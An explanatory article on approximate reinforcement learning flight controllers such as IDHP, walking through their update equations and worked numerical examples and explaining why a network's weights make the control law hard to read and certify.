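# Why reinforcement learning controllers are hard to understand, and what this means for certifying them

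## What is an approximate reinforcement learning controller?

A flight controller turns measurements and commands into movements of an aircraft's control surfaces. It follows a rule called the control law, which engineers normally write themselves. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns the control law by trial and error instead. The agent acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score over time. An approximate reinforcement learning controller stores what it has learned in function approximators, which are formulas with adjustable parameters that approximate an unknown function. Today these are mostly neural networks.

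*Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Increase Transparency of Reinforcement Learning* (van Zijl, 2022, Delft University of Technology) studies such a controller in a detailed simulation of a Cessna Citation, a small business jet. Part of the controller's job is to make the aircraft follow a commanded pitch rate, the speed at which the nose rises or falls. To do this, it sets the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail, to an angle between −20.05 and 14.90 degrees fifty times a second. A positive angle pushes the nose down.

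### States, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning developed in artificial intelligence and has its own words for several concepts that control engineers already used. *Reinforcement learning for control* (Buşoniu, de Bruin and colleagues, 2018) matches the two vocabularies. The state x is what the controller measures at a given moment. For the Citation's pitch controller, the state consists of the pitch rate, the pitch angle, the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) and the gap between actual and commanded pitch rate. The action u is the elevator deflection. The policy π is the control law, u = π(x).

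The standard theory assumes the Markov property, which means that the current state and action determine the probabilities of everything that comes next. In practice, this often holds only approximately. For example, the pitch controller's four inputs don't include airspeed, although the same elevator deflection produces more force at a higher speed.

After each action the agent receives a reward. Van Zijl's reward for the pitch task is the squared tracking error with a minus sign in front:

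r = −(q′ − c)²

Here c is the commanded pitch rate and q′ is the pitch rate one time step later. If the command is 2 degrees per second and the aircraft reaches 1.5, the reward is −0.25. A perfect match gives a reward of zero, the highest possible. The reward depends only on this match, so it does not penalize a jerky ride or wear on the elevator hinge.

The agent's aim is a high total of rewards over time, which is known as the return:

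G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Van Zijl set it to 0.8. At fifty steps a second, an error a fifth of a second away then counts about a tenth as much as an immediate one. This short horizon is probably fine for pitch rate, since the aircraft responds quickly to the elevator.

The value function V(x) is the return the agent can expect if it starts in state x and follows its policy. Suppose a policy leaves the aircraft one degree per second short of the command forever. Every reward is then −1, so the value is −1 − 0.8 − 0.64 − … = −5. A policy that halves the error at every step has a value of about −0.31 from the same starting point, so it is better.

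Nobody has to add up an endless series to get these numbers. The value of a state equals the next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. This is the Bellman equation:

V(x) = E[r + γV(x′)]

E stands for the average over whatever chance may bring, such as gusts, and x′ is the next state. For the aircraft that always lags, the equation reads −5 = −1 + 0.8 × (−5), which is true. The best possible policy satisfies a version with a maximum in it:

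V⋆(x) = max over u of E[r + γV⋆(x′)]

In words, the best elevator deflection is the one with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value.

The agent can also use the Bellman equation to learn V. It starts with a guess for V, flies one step, and compares the two sides of the equation. The difference, r + γV(x′) − V(x), is called the temporal-difference error. If the guess for the lagging aircraft was −4, the error is −1 − 3.2 + 4 = −0.2, so the guess was too high and the agent lowers it a little. Repeated often enough, these corrections bring the guess to −5. The agent learns from experience alone, without using equations of motion.

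The agent needs varied experience, because it can't learn what the elevator does without moving it. During training, van Zijl therefore added a wave to the elevator command, with an amplitude of one degree that faded over several seconds.

### From tables to networks

The simplest way to store values is a table with one cell per state. This works for problems the size of a board game but not for aircraft. Van Zijl points out that ten variables with two settings each make 1,024 combinations, while ten variables with ten settings each make ten billion. Pitch rate and angle of attack vary continuously, so a table has to divide them into steps. With a hundred steps for each of the pitch controller's four inputs, the table would have 100 million cells. At fifty measurements a second, an aircraft that never entered the same cell twice would need 23 days to visit them all, and it would have tried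 only one elevator position in each.

A table's inability to generalise is a bigger problem than the memory it needs. What the agent learned when the aircraft was pitching at 1.5 degrees per second doesn't help it at 1.6 if the two fall in different cells. A function approximator replaces the cells with a formula whose parameters, or weights, all states share, so a correction made in one state shifts the estimates for many others. This also means that one can no longer point to a single cell that holds the answer for a given state. Van Zijl notes that generalisation makes learning more powerful but often makes the policy harder to explain.

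One simple approximator is a weighted sum of fixed functions of the state. The designer chooses the functions, and the agent learns only the weights. This takes little data and computation, but the designer must know beforehand which functions suit the problem. Neural networks require much less of this knowledge, which is a large part of their appeal.

A neural network consists of layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, usually adds a constant (the bias), and sends the sum through a fixed curve. In the Citation's pitch controller there are no biases and the curve is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shape that levels off at −1 and 1:

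h = tanh(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄)

The hidden layer has ten such neurons, each with its own four weights. A last neuron takes a weighted sum of their ten results and compresses it into the elevator's range. The output is a deviation from the trim setting, which is the elevator deflection that holds the aircraft steady. This calculation from input to output is called the forward pass. It uses 50 weights in all and can be done by hand with a pocket calculator.

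Training runs in the other direction. A loss function measures how wrong the output was, and backpropagation works out, layer by layer from the output back to the input, how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. It is the chain rule of calculus, applied many times over. Every weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new w = old w − η × (slope of the loss with respect to w)

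The learning rate η sets the step size. A rate that is too small slows learning, and one that is too large can make it unstable.

### Actor and critic

Many controllers of this kind use two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, which maps the state to an elevator deflection. The critic estimates the value function, or in some designs its slope with respect to the state, and is used to train the actor.

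In a simplified learning cycle, the actor reads the state and sets the elevator. The aircraft responds, and the agent computes the reward. The temporal-difference error measures how far off the critic was, and backpropagation adjusts the critic's weights. To improve the actor, the algorithm multiplies the rate at which the value changes with elevator deflection by the rate at which the deflection changes with each of the actor's weights. The product gives the direction in which to move each weight. An agent can also learn without a critic, directly from the returns it collects, but returns vary so much between trials that van Zijl considers the basic method infeasible for most applications.

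The Citation controller, called Incremental Dual Heuristic Programming (IDHP), belongs to a family called adaptive critic designs, in which a critic trains an actor, often while the machine is running. IDHP also has an incremental model, a local linear description of the aircraft that the controller re-estimates from each new measurement.

### Frozen controllers and controllers that keep learning

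The literature uses "offline" in two ways. For Buşoniu and colleagues, offline learning uses a batch of data collected from the system in advance, while online learning takes place with the controller in the loop. In the flight control studies that van Zijl reviews, offline training can also mean practice in a simulator that the researchers reset whenever the aircraft becomes unstable. Neither usage specifies whether the weights still change once the aircraft is in service, which matters most to a certifier. A frozen controller has fixed weights, so it keeps the control law that engineers tested, but continuing learning may change that law.

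IDHP was designed to keep learning. In the simulation, it tracked the commanded pitch rate stably after about 15 seconds of practice, with no earlier training. Its weights then continued to change throughout a 270-second flight with climbs, descents and turns.

Most current work uses a different approach. Raguse, Kracke and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty*, report that larger actor-critic methods dominate research on fixed-wing aircraft. Developers commonly train these in simulation and randomly vary the simulated aircraft, so that the policy can cope with a real one that differs from the model. Raguse and colleagues also describe how a policy that receives a short history of measurements can infer the aircraft's characteristics from them and respond accordingly. Its behaviour adapts even though its weights are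 fixed. A policy with "frozen" parameters can therefore respond differently to the same momentary measurement, depending on the measurements that came before it.

### What an engineer can read

Compare all this with what airliners use now. A classical controller for the same task might contain the law

u = k(q − c)

where q is the current pitch rate. With k = 0.5, every degree per second of excess pitch rate adds half a degree of nose-down elevator. Practical versions, known as PID controllers, add a term for the accumulated error and one for its rate of change. Since an aircraft handles differently at different speeds and altitudes, engineers tune a set of coefficients, or gains, for each of several flight conditions, and the controller switches between the sets in flight. This is gain scheduling. An engineer can look up the gain for a given condition and say what the elevator will do and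 whether its sign makes sense.

PID controllers have readable gains, but Van Zijl lists four drawbacks: tuning takes a long time, the result depends on an accurate model of the aircraft, stability is not guaranteed when motions about different axes affect each other, and the controller has little tolerance for faults that nobody planned for. These drawbacks are the reasons for trying reinforcement learning. The two methods can also be combined. In the Citation simulation, a PID controller turns the desired altitude into a pitch-rate command, and reinforcement learning handles only the innermost step, from pitch rate to elevator.

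Van Zijl uses three terms to describe the difference in readability. Something is transparent if it is "inherently understandable", as a single gain is. Interpretability is "the ability to explain something in terms understandable to a human". Explainability is the ability to make a decision process understandable while still giving an accurate notion of it. So a network could be explainable without being transparent, if a second method produced a faithful account of it. The terms overlap somewhat, since the thesis's review chapter uses "interpretable" for methods that people understand unaided. Van Zijl also treats transparency as a matter of degree and explanation as relative to an audience. Van Zijl chose researchers and control experts as the audience, and judged the technology too immature to explain to regulators.

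By these definitions IDHP is opaque, and van Zijl gives two causes. The first is the complexity of the function approximators. The control law is not visible in the networks that compute it, so it is hard for an engineer to tell what the elevator will do at a given pitch rate. The second is the architecture, with its many forward and backward routes. Signals travel forward to produce actions and estimates, and derivatives travel backward to change the weights. These routes make it hard to tell why the weights have their current values and, if the controller is still learning, what the elevator will do a minute from now. This diagnosis is a plausible reading of the design, but van Zijl did not test it on people, for example by asking engineers to predict what controllers of different complexity would do.

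The word "deep" is a poor guide to a network's size, which affects how hard the network is to understand. Van Zijl's introduction counts any machine learning with a neural network as deep learning, but a later chapter reserves "deep" for networks with more than one hidden layer. By the second definition, the Citation pitch controller is not deep, because it has a single hidden layer of ten neurons. Van Zijl also cites an attitude controller by Dally and Van Kampen with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, which has 5,056 weights and 134 biases. That is about a hundred times as many parameters as the pitch controller has, and a method that makes the small network understandable may not work on the large one.

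### Learned controllers in the air

Much of this research, including van Zijl's and that of Raguse and colleagues, has stayed in simulation, but some learned controllers have flown on real aircraft. Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*, describe how NASA and Boeing flew neural networks on a modified F-15 between 1999 and 2009, first with fixed weights and later with weights that changed in flight. The later networks improved pitch control under structural damage, but with faulty control surfaces they sometimes led to pilot-induced roll oscillations. This was neural adaptive control, which, unlike reinforcement learning, does not use rewards. Incremental Approximate Dynamic Programming (iADP), a reinforcement learning controller that uses matrices instead of neural networks, has also flown in tests. The most prominent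 recent cases are military. DARPA (2026), the US military's research agency, announced in July 2026 that an AI agent was flying a modified F-16 with a pilot aboard who can take back control by flipping a switch. An earlier agent had flown a dogfight in the X-62A, an experimental F-16. Ryan (2026), in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, reports that in April 2026 the same aircraft made 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights, using live infrared data. Neither DARPA nor Ryan specifies how the developers trained these agents, so the flights show that AI can fly a fighter, but not how much of that ability came from reinforcement learning.

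## What signals pass through the controller at each time step?

Van Zijl attributes part of IDHP's opacity to its many forward and backward routes, all of which can be seen in a single time step. *Online Adaptive Incremental Reinforcement Learning Flight Control for a CS-25 Class Aircraft* (Heyer, Kroezen and van Kampen, 2020) describes the version of IDHP that van Zijl later adapted, and tests it on a simulated Citation. (CS-25 is the European certification standard for large aeroplanes.) The controller has an actor, a critic, an incremental model and a target critic, which is a copy of the critic that changes more slowly.

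Each time step lasts 20 milliseconds. The controller measures the new state, updates the actor and the critic, updates the model, and then uses the updated actor to set the elevator. It therefore always learns from the step that has just ended. Below, x is the state at the start of that step, u is the elevator deflection, and x′ is the state at the end.

### The forward routes

The actor sets the elevator, the aircraft responds, and the sensors measure x′. The controller also stores the previous state and deflection, because the incremental model uses changes from one step to the next.

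The new state then enters the reward formula. IDHP uses only the slope of the reward, ∂r/∂x′, which is the rate at which the reward changes with the new state. For the pitch task, the slope with respect to pitch rate is minus twice the tracking error. If the command is 2 degrees per second and the aircraft reaches 1.5, the slope is −2 × (1.5 − 2) = +1, so a slightly higher pitch rate would have increased the reward. The controller doesn't have to learn this derivative, because the designers wrote the reward formula.

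The critic also deals in slopes. It doesn't estimate the value V(x) but

λ(x) = ∂V/∂x

which for the pitch controller is three numbers, one each for pitch rate, angle of attack and pitch angle. They give the change in expected return if that variable were slightly higher. This suits the actor, which needs to know in which direction to move the elevator and not how good the present situation is. In each step the controller runs the critic twice, on the old state and on the new one, and runs the target critic once, on the new state.

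### How the incremental model learns

The incremental model is the only part that isn't a neural network. It describes the aircraft near its current condition as

Δx′ ≈ F·Δx + G·Δu

Here Δx and Δu are the latest changes in state and elevator deflection, and Δx′ is the change in state that follows. The state matrix F describes the effect of the aircraft's own motion, and the input matrix G describes the effect of the elevator. For pitch control, F has nine entries and G has three. The approximation comes from cutting a Taylor expansion after its first-order terms, so it is accurate only if measurements are frequent and the aircraft's behaviour changes slowly between them.

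The controller estimates both matrices by recursive least squares, a method that corrects the estimates after every measurement without storing the old ones. First it predicts the change in state from the current estimates. The prediction error, known as the innovation, is

ε = Δx′ − (F·Δx + G·Δu)

Then it corrects the estimates. With Θ for the entries of F and G together, and X for Δx and Δu stacked in one column, the rule is

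new Θ = old Θ + ΛXε / (κ + XᵀΛX)

The covariance matrix Λ measures how uncertain the estimates are. A large Λ allows large corrections, and it shrinks as evidence comes in:

new Λ = (1/κ) × [Λ − ΛXXᵀΛ / (κ + XᵀΛX)]

The forgetting factor κ controls how fast old measurements lose their influence. Heyer and colleagues set it to 1, which means that nothing is forgotten. With a lower value, Λ grows exponentially during long stretches of steady flight, and the estimates jump when the aircraft next manoeuvres, even if nothing about the aircraft has changed. But the estimator becomes less adaptive over time when κ = 1, so they reset Λ when the innovation suddenly rises. In one simulated flight, they halved the effect of the ailerons, the surfaces that roll the aircraft, and the estimated effect on roll rate fell from 0.24 to 0.12.

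The estimates start with F as the identity matrix (each change in state simply carries over), G at zero and Λ very large. The sign of G can then come out wrong. Suppose a machine with one state truly follows Δx′ = 0.9Δx − 0.5Δu, and in the first measurement the state has changed by 1 and the action by −0.1. The true response is 0.95 and the predicted one is 1, so the innovation is −0.05. The update rule divides the correction between F and G in proportion to the changes in state and action, which lowers F from 1 to about 0.95 and raises G from 0 to about 0.005. G is now positive when it should be negative, although the measurement was perfect, because one measurement gives only one equation for two unknowns. Without sensor noise, a second measurement in which state and action changed in different proportions would correct both estimates.

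The networks learn from the measured state, not the one the model predicts, and take only the slopes F and G from the model. Heyer and colleagues chose this arrangement to make the controller less sensitive to a poor model.

### The critic's update

The rule for the critic comes from the Bellman equation, V(x) = r + γV(x′), leaving out chance. If the two sides are equal, they must also change equally when x changes a little. By the chain rule, a correct critic therefore satisfies

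λ(x) = [∂r/∂x′ + γλ(x′)] · ∂x′/∂x

The last factor is the awkward one. The old state affects the new state through the aircraft's own motion, which F describes. It also affects it through the controller, because a different state would have made the actor set a different deflection, and G describes what that deflection would have done. So

∂x′/∂x = F + G · ∂u/∂x

Getting ∂u/∂x takes a backward pass through the actor, from its output to its inputs. Pitch rate enters the actor twice, once by itself and once inside the tracking error, so its slope is the sum of two contributions. The critic's error is then

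e = λ(x) − [∂r/∂x′ + γλₜ(x′)] · (F + G · ∂u/∂x)

where λₜ is the output of the target critic. The part after the minus sign is the target, the value that the critic should have given. Computing it takes the reward formula, the target critic, both model matrices and the actor. If any of these is off, the critic learns the wrong slopes.

Backpropagation then carries the error into the critic's weights:

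new w_C = old w_C − η_C · e · ∂λ(x)/∂w_C

The target critic is there because the critic would otherwise chase itself. A correction to λ(x) also shifts λ(x′), since the same weights produce both, and the target moves with it. The target critic follows at a distance:

new w_T = τ · new w_C + (1 − τ) · old w_T

With τ = 0.01 it takes 69 steps, about 1.4 seconds, to close half of any gap.

Heyer and colleagues measured the benefit of the target critic in 1,000 simulated training runs, half of them with it, each starting from a random elevator offset. They counted a run as a failure only if a number in the computer overflowed, so a run could count as a success even if the aircraft flew in a way that would frighten passengers. The failure rate was 5.2% without the target critic and zero with it, though zero failures in 500 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. Failures usually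 began when the critic's weights grew fast. This made the actor's gradients grow too, and the actor then made changes so large that it could not recover. The target critic also slowed learning, and most runs with it settled on a similar policy about 20 seconds later than runs without it.

### The actor's update

The actor's loss is the negative of the value, −[r + γV(x′)]. Its slope with respect to the actor's weights is

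−[∂r/∂x′ + γλ(x′)] · G · ∂u/∂w_A

From left to right, the first term is how the return depends on the new state, which comes from the reward formula and the critic. The second is how the new state depends on the elevator, which is given by the input matrix. The third is how the elevator depends on each weight, which is computed by backpropagation through the actor. F is not used. The weights then move a small step against the slope.

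Since G multiplies everything, an actor whose model still has G = 0 learns nothing. If G has the wrong sign, the actor learns the opposite of what it should.

The paper's equation for this update uses the critic's new weights, but its step-by-step algorithm uses the old ones. The difference is slight when the corrections are small, but someone trying to reproduce a learned controller exactly would have to know which version ran.

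These are all the routes in one step:

| Route | Direction | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| State and command → actor → elevator | forward | flying the aircraft |
| Elevator → aircraft → new state | forward | flying, and data for every update |
| New state and command → reward slope | forward | critic's target, actor's update |
| Old state → critic | forward | critic's error |
| New state → critic | forward | actor's update |
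| New state → target critic | forward | critic's target |
| Latest changes in state and elevator → model | forward | innovation |
| New state → F → old state | backward | critic's target |
| New state → G → elevator → actor → old state | backward | critic's target |
| Critic's error → critic's weights | backward | critic's update |
| New state → G → elevator → actor's weights | backward | actor's update |

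Two other transfers are neither forward nor backward. The innovation corrects F and G, and the critic's weights are gradually mixed into the target critic's. The block diagram in the paper by Heyer and colleagues shows only the forward signals, so a reader has to work out the backward ones from the equations.

If the networks have no biases, as in van Zijl's version, the pitch controller updates 218 numbers at each time step: 50 weights in the actor, 70 in the critic, 70 in the target critic, 12 entries in F and G, and 16 in Λ. A separate controller for roll and yaw has its own actor, critic, target critic, F, G and Λ. After the initial training, the learning rates drop to a fifth of their earlier values.

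An engineer can check each line of the calculation separately. The whole calculation is hard to understand because the output of nearly every line feeds into another, and it restarts fifty times a second from slightly different numbers.

### Do other designs need so many routes?

IDHP is derived from Dual Heuristic Programming (DHP). *Adaptive Critic Designs* (Prokhorov and Wunsch, 1997) compares DHP with a simpler related method, Heuristic Dynamic Programming (HDP).

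In HDP the critic estimates the value itself. Checking the estimate requires only the reward and the critic's outputs for two successive states, so no derivative has to pass through the actor or a model. The actor's update still needs slopes, which HDP gets by backpropagating through the critic to its inputs and then through a model of the machine. In DHP the critic outputs the slopes directly, so the actor's update doesn't need to backpropagate through the critic. But the critic's update needs the longer calculation above, in which derivatives pass through the model and the actor. IDHP passes derivatives along the same paths as DHP, but replaces DHP's model, typically a neural network that covers the machine's whole range of behaviour, with the local matrices F and G.

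Both designs also have an action-dependent form, in which the critic receives the action as an additional input. The actor can then get its slopes straight from the critic. Van Zijl's review sorts the designs by where they need a model:

| Design | Critic's output | Model in critic's update? | Model in actor's update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDP | value | no | yes |
| Action-dependent HDP | value | no | no |
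| DHP and IDHP | slopes of the value | yes | yes |
| Action-dependent DHP | slopes of the value | yes | no |

A certifier might well prefer the second row, but designs with fewer routes have tended to perform worse. Prokhorov and Wunsch tried HDP and DHP on a simulated machine with two inputs and two outputs, and the tracking error was 0.68 with HDP and 0.32 with DHP. DHP also balanced a real ball on a real beam, but they could not get HDP to do so because its critic was too inaccurate to train the actor. Their explanation is that a network trained on slopes approximates slopes better than a network trained on values. This is plausible, though a handful of small problems can't show that the extra routing is always worth it. According to van Zijl's review, globalized DHP, whose critic outputs both the value and its slopes, gains little for a lot more computation.

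The older training procedure was also easier to follow because Prokhorov and Wunsch trained the model beforehand and held the critic's weights fixed while the actor learned. IDHP updates the model, the critic and the actor within the same 20 milliseconds, so the timing of a change in behaviour gives little indication of which part caused it.

Recent designs are no simpler. The controller in *Lyapunov Function-guided Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* (2025) still has an incremental model and a delayed target critic. Within one time step, it can also update the critic repeatedly until its loss falls below a threshold, then update the actor repeatedly until its loss starts to reverse direction. Derivatives may therefore pass along the same paths many times between two measurements.

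### One step in numbers

The interaction is easier to see in a machine with one state and one weight per network. Let the state be x = 1 and the command 0. The actor is u = w·x with w = 0.2, so the action is 0.2. The machine truly follows

x′ = 0.9x − 0.5u

which gives x′ = 0.8. The reward is −(x′)². The critic is λ(x) = c·x with c = −1, where c is now the critic's weight and no longer the commanded pitch rate. The target critic starts as an exact copy. The discount factor is 0.8, both learning rates are 0.1, and both updates use the old weights.

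Suppose first that the model is right, with F = 0.9 and G = −0.5. Both updates contain the same bracket, the slope of the return with respect to the new state:

∂r/∂x′ + γλ(x′) = −1.6 + 0.8 × (−0.8) = −2.24

It is negative because the state is above the command, and pushing it higher would make matters worse. For the actor, ∂u/∂w = x = 1, so the gradient is

−(−2.24) × (−0.5) × 1 = −1.12

and w rises from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.112 = 0.312. That is an improvement. Starting again from x = 1, the new actor would bring the state down to 0.744 instead of 0.8.

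For the critic, the backward pass through the actor gives ∂u/∂x = w = 0.2, so

∂x′/∂x = 0.9 + (−0.5) × 0.2 = 0.8

The target is −2.24 × 0.8 = −1.792. The critic's output was −1, so the error is −1 + 1.792 = 0.792, and c moves from −1 to −1.079. This is also the right direction, since the exact answer for an actor with w = 0.2 is about −2.62. With τ = 0.01, the target critic moves only to −1.0008.

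If the model estimates the input effect as +0.5 instead of −0.5, the measured state, action, next state and reward stay the same, but the actor's gradient becomes +1.12 and w falls to 0.088. From x = 1, the updated actor would bring the state down only to 0.856, so it performs worse than before the update. The same wrong estimate also changes the critic's update, where ∂x′/∂x becomes 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1, the target becomes −2.24, the error becomes 1.24, and c moves to −1.124.

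After one step, the critic's corrupted weight of −1.124 is closer to the exact value of −2.62 than the uncorrupted weight is, so comparing it with the exact value would not have exposed the fault. If the actor stayed fixed and the model stayed wrong, the critic's weight would pass −2.62 and settle at about −4.44.

Prokhorov and Wunsch describe HDP's critic as learning without a model, so under HDP the wrong sign would have affected only the actor in this step.

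An engineer cannot tell from the actor's weight alone how it reached its value. An actor that started at −0.041 and learned from a correct model would also have reached 0.088. To distinguish the two histories, the engineer would need the model's estimate from that step, which the controller overwrites 20 milliseconds later.

### How often is the model wrong?

Li and van Kampen (2025), in *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control*, point out that the estimated input effect starts at zero and may at first have the opposite sign to the true one, which can reverse the actor's update. Their controller is an incremental version of HDP, but the input matrix enters its actor's update in the same way. They assume that the estimator eventually finds the right sign, which they check in simulation but do not prove.

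The Citation results suggest that the assumption is usually reasonable. Heyer and colleagues found that nearly all entries of the matrices settled within ten seconds. The exception was the effect of the rudder on roll rate, which the estimator first got wrong and then slowly corrected. They attribute this partly to the training, in which they added a fading wave to the elevator and aileron commands but not to the rudder command, so the estimator had less rudder movement to learn from.

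The size of the estimates seems to matter much less than the sign. In *Partial, Noisy and Qualitative Models for Adaptive Critic Based Neurocontrol*, Shannon trained DHP controllers with deliberately poor models on a standard nonlinear test problem. With an exact model, the average tracking error was 0.30. Replacing every derivative in the model with +1 or −1, according to its sign, raised the error only to 0.40. Multiplying the derivatives by random factors between 0 and 2 gave 0.37, while adding random numbers between −1 and 1 gave 0.53. On a second problem, balancing a pole on a cart, small amounts of added noise could make training fail altogether, but large random scaling did little harm. The difference may arise because added noise can flip a derivative's sign, while multiplying by a positive factor cannot, although Shannon did not test reversed signs separately.

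A wrong sign that lasts for one step can still leave a mark. Suppose that in the scalar example the model is correct from the second step on, and nothing disturbs the machine. The state then shrinks towards zero, the gradients shrink with it, and learning stops. With a correct model throughout, w ends up at about 0.45. With the single wrong estimate at the start, it ends up at about 0.31. (The best value is 1.8, which neither gets near, because there is too little left to learn from once the state is close to zero.)

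An aircraft that keeps manoeuvring has more chance to recover. In another simulated flight, Heyer and colleagues added random noise to the weights of the actor that controls roll and yaw, just as the aircraft entered a turn. Tracking got worse, but within ten seconds the actor had found a near-optimal policy again. Its weights had settled on different values than before.

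## Why can the control law not be read from the network's weights?

If engineers freeze the Citation's pitch controller, the critic, the incremental model and the backward routes no longer matter, because the actor alone sets the elevator. An engineer can print the actor's weights and calculate the elevator deflection for any state, but can't tell at a glance from those weights how the controller will fly the aircraft.

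### Fifty weights instead of four gains

Of the actor's 50 weights, 40 lead into the ten hidden neurons and 10 lead out of them. A linear law for the same task would have four coefficients:

u = a₁q + a₂α + a₃θ + a₄e

Here q is the pitch rate, α the angle of attack, θ the pitch angle and e the pitch-rate error.

Larger networks can do more. *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control* (Dally and van Kampen, 2022) describes a trained jet controller that completed a climbing turn with the rudder jammed at 15 degrees. Its attitude network has the 5,056 weights that van Zijl counted: 9 × 64 from the inputs, 64 × 64 between the two hidden layers and 64 × 6 to the outputs.

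The number of parameters is a convenient but crude measure of interpretability. Researchers often use it, as does *ORCAID* (2026), which describes a method for turning policies into rules. A gain-scheduled controller with four gains for each of twelve flight conditions has 48 parameters, about as many as the actor, but an engineer can still read it because each gain applies to one input in one condition. In the actor, a change in pitch rate reaches the elevator through all ten neurons at once. The larger network has 64 × 64 = 4,096 paths from each input to each output.

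For small signals the paths add up neatly. The curve tanh(z) is almost equal to z when z is small, so the whole network is almost linear. Apart from the scaling of the output, its gain for pitch rate is

a₁ ≈ v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + v₁₀w₁₀

where wⱼ is the weight from pitch rate to neuron j and vⱼ is the weight from neuron j to the output. An engineer can work this out in a minute. The individual terms mean little, though. If one neuron contributes +3 and the others −2.8 between them, the gain is +0.2, and someone who looked only at the largest weights would get it badly wrong.

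### Where the straight line ends

Two hidden neurons are enough to show what can happen with larger signals. Let e be the pitch-rate error and α the deviation of the angle of attack from its usual value, both in scaled units, and let the elevator command be

u = tanh(2e + α) − tanh(e − α)

For small inputs this is about (2e + α) − (e − α) = e + 2α. That looks sensible, since a nose that rises too fast gets nose-down elevator. With e = α = 0.1, the linear formula gives 0.300 and the network gives 0.291. For larger errors the two part company:

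| Error e | Linear formula, α = 0 | Network, α = 0 | Linear formula, α = 1 | Network, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.52 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 2.1 | 1.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 2.5 | 1.43 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.00 | 5 | 0.04 |

With α = 0, the correction peaks at an error of about 0.53 and then fades because the neurons saturate. Once a neuron's weighted sum passes about 3, its output is within half a percent of 1 and barely changes as the sum grows. At an error of 3, both neurons have saturated and their outputs almost cancel. A controller that corrects small errors and ignores large ones would be dangerous, but none of its weights (a 2, some 1s and some −1s) looks dangerous.

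The two inputs also interact. Raising the error from 0 to 1 increases the command by 0.20 when α = 0 and decreases it by 0.53 when α = 1. So the angle of attack changes both the size and the sign of the gain for pitch-rate error.

An engineer can calculate an upper bound on the linear formula's error. The gap between tanh(z) and z is never larger than |z|³/3, so the bound is the sum of |z|³/3 over the neurons, with each term multiplied by the size of that neuron's outgoing weight. For e = α = 0.1 the bound is 0.009, very close to the actual error. For e = 1 and α = 0 it is 3, which is too large to be useful.

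The Citation's actor may well have stayed in the range where the linear formula works. Using SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among its inputs, van Zijl found linear relations between the inputs and the elevator throughout the simulated flight, and thought this was likely because the network and task were simple. Small signals probably helped too, since the elevator stayed within about 1.5 degrees of its trim setting, out of a range of 35 degrees, which kept at least the output neuron on the straight part of its curve. A violent upset would produce larger signals, and a linear law fitted to a calm flight doesn't show how the same fifty weights would respond to them.

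### Billions of copies of the same controller

Different sets of weights can also produce the same control law. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their weights, does not change the control law. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of all the weights into a neuron and of the weight out of it also leaves the law unchanged. In the example above, −tanh(e − α) equals +tanh(α − e).

Ten neurons can be arranged in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, each with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 choices of sign. If the neurons all differ and each affects the output, about 3.7 billion weight settings produce the same function. In Dally and van Kampen's network, reordering the neurons within each of the two hidden layers gives about 10¹⁷⁸ such settings.

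Having so many copies is less of a problem than it seems, because they all fly identically and an engineer can choose a standard one, for example by making every outgoing weight positive and sorting the neurons by size. But comparing two trained controllers weight by weight is meaningless until someone has matched up their neurons.

Weight settings that behave almost alike are more troublesome than exact copies, because two such controllers could match in calm flight but respond differently in an upset. While signals are small, only the four gains matter, and they fix just four combinations of the fifty weights. The weights can therefore vary in 46 other directions with hardly any effect on the elevator. Something similar may explain why the roll and yaw actor that Heyer and colleagues disturbed recovered with different weights.

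### Does accuracy require opacity?

If many different controllers fly about equally well, perhaps one of them is readable. Researchers disagree about whether to expect this, as part of a wider dispute about accuracy and interpretability.

Van Zijl presents the usual view in a diagram that shows neural networks as more powerful than decision trees but harder to understand. Van Zijl adds that simple models can be perfectly accurate for simple tasks, but argues that aircraft need complex models because their dynamics are complex and nonlinear.

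*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) calls the necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. It criticizes a DARPA diagram of the trade-off that has no units on its axes and is not based on data. Rudin argues that simple models often do as well as complex ones when the inputs are structured and meaningful. For example, three if-then rules based on age, sex and prior offences had error rates on Florida data similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. However, this example says little about neural networks, because COMPAS is a black box only because its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if published. A more relevant example is a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, where the performance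 of different algorithms on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results helped more, because it exposed errors in the data.

Rudin also argues from theory that if the Rashomon set, the set of all models about as accurate as the best one, is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives assumptions under which this can be proved, and *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports proofs, for specific cases, that noisy data tend to produce large Rashomon sets. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) adds that the effect may be weaker in problems without noise, which may include van Zijl's simulation because it assumed perfect measurements. Feedback may be a separate reason to expect many good controllers. A controller that measures again after 20 milliseconds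 can correct much of its small errors, so quite different gains may track well.

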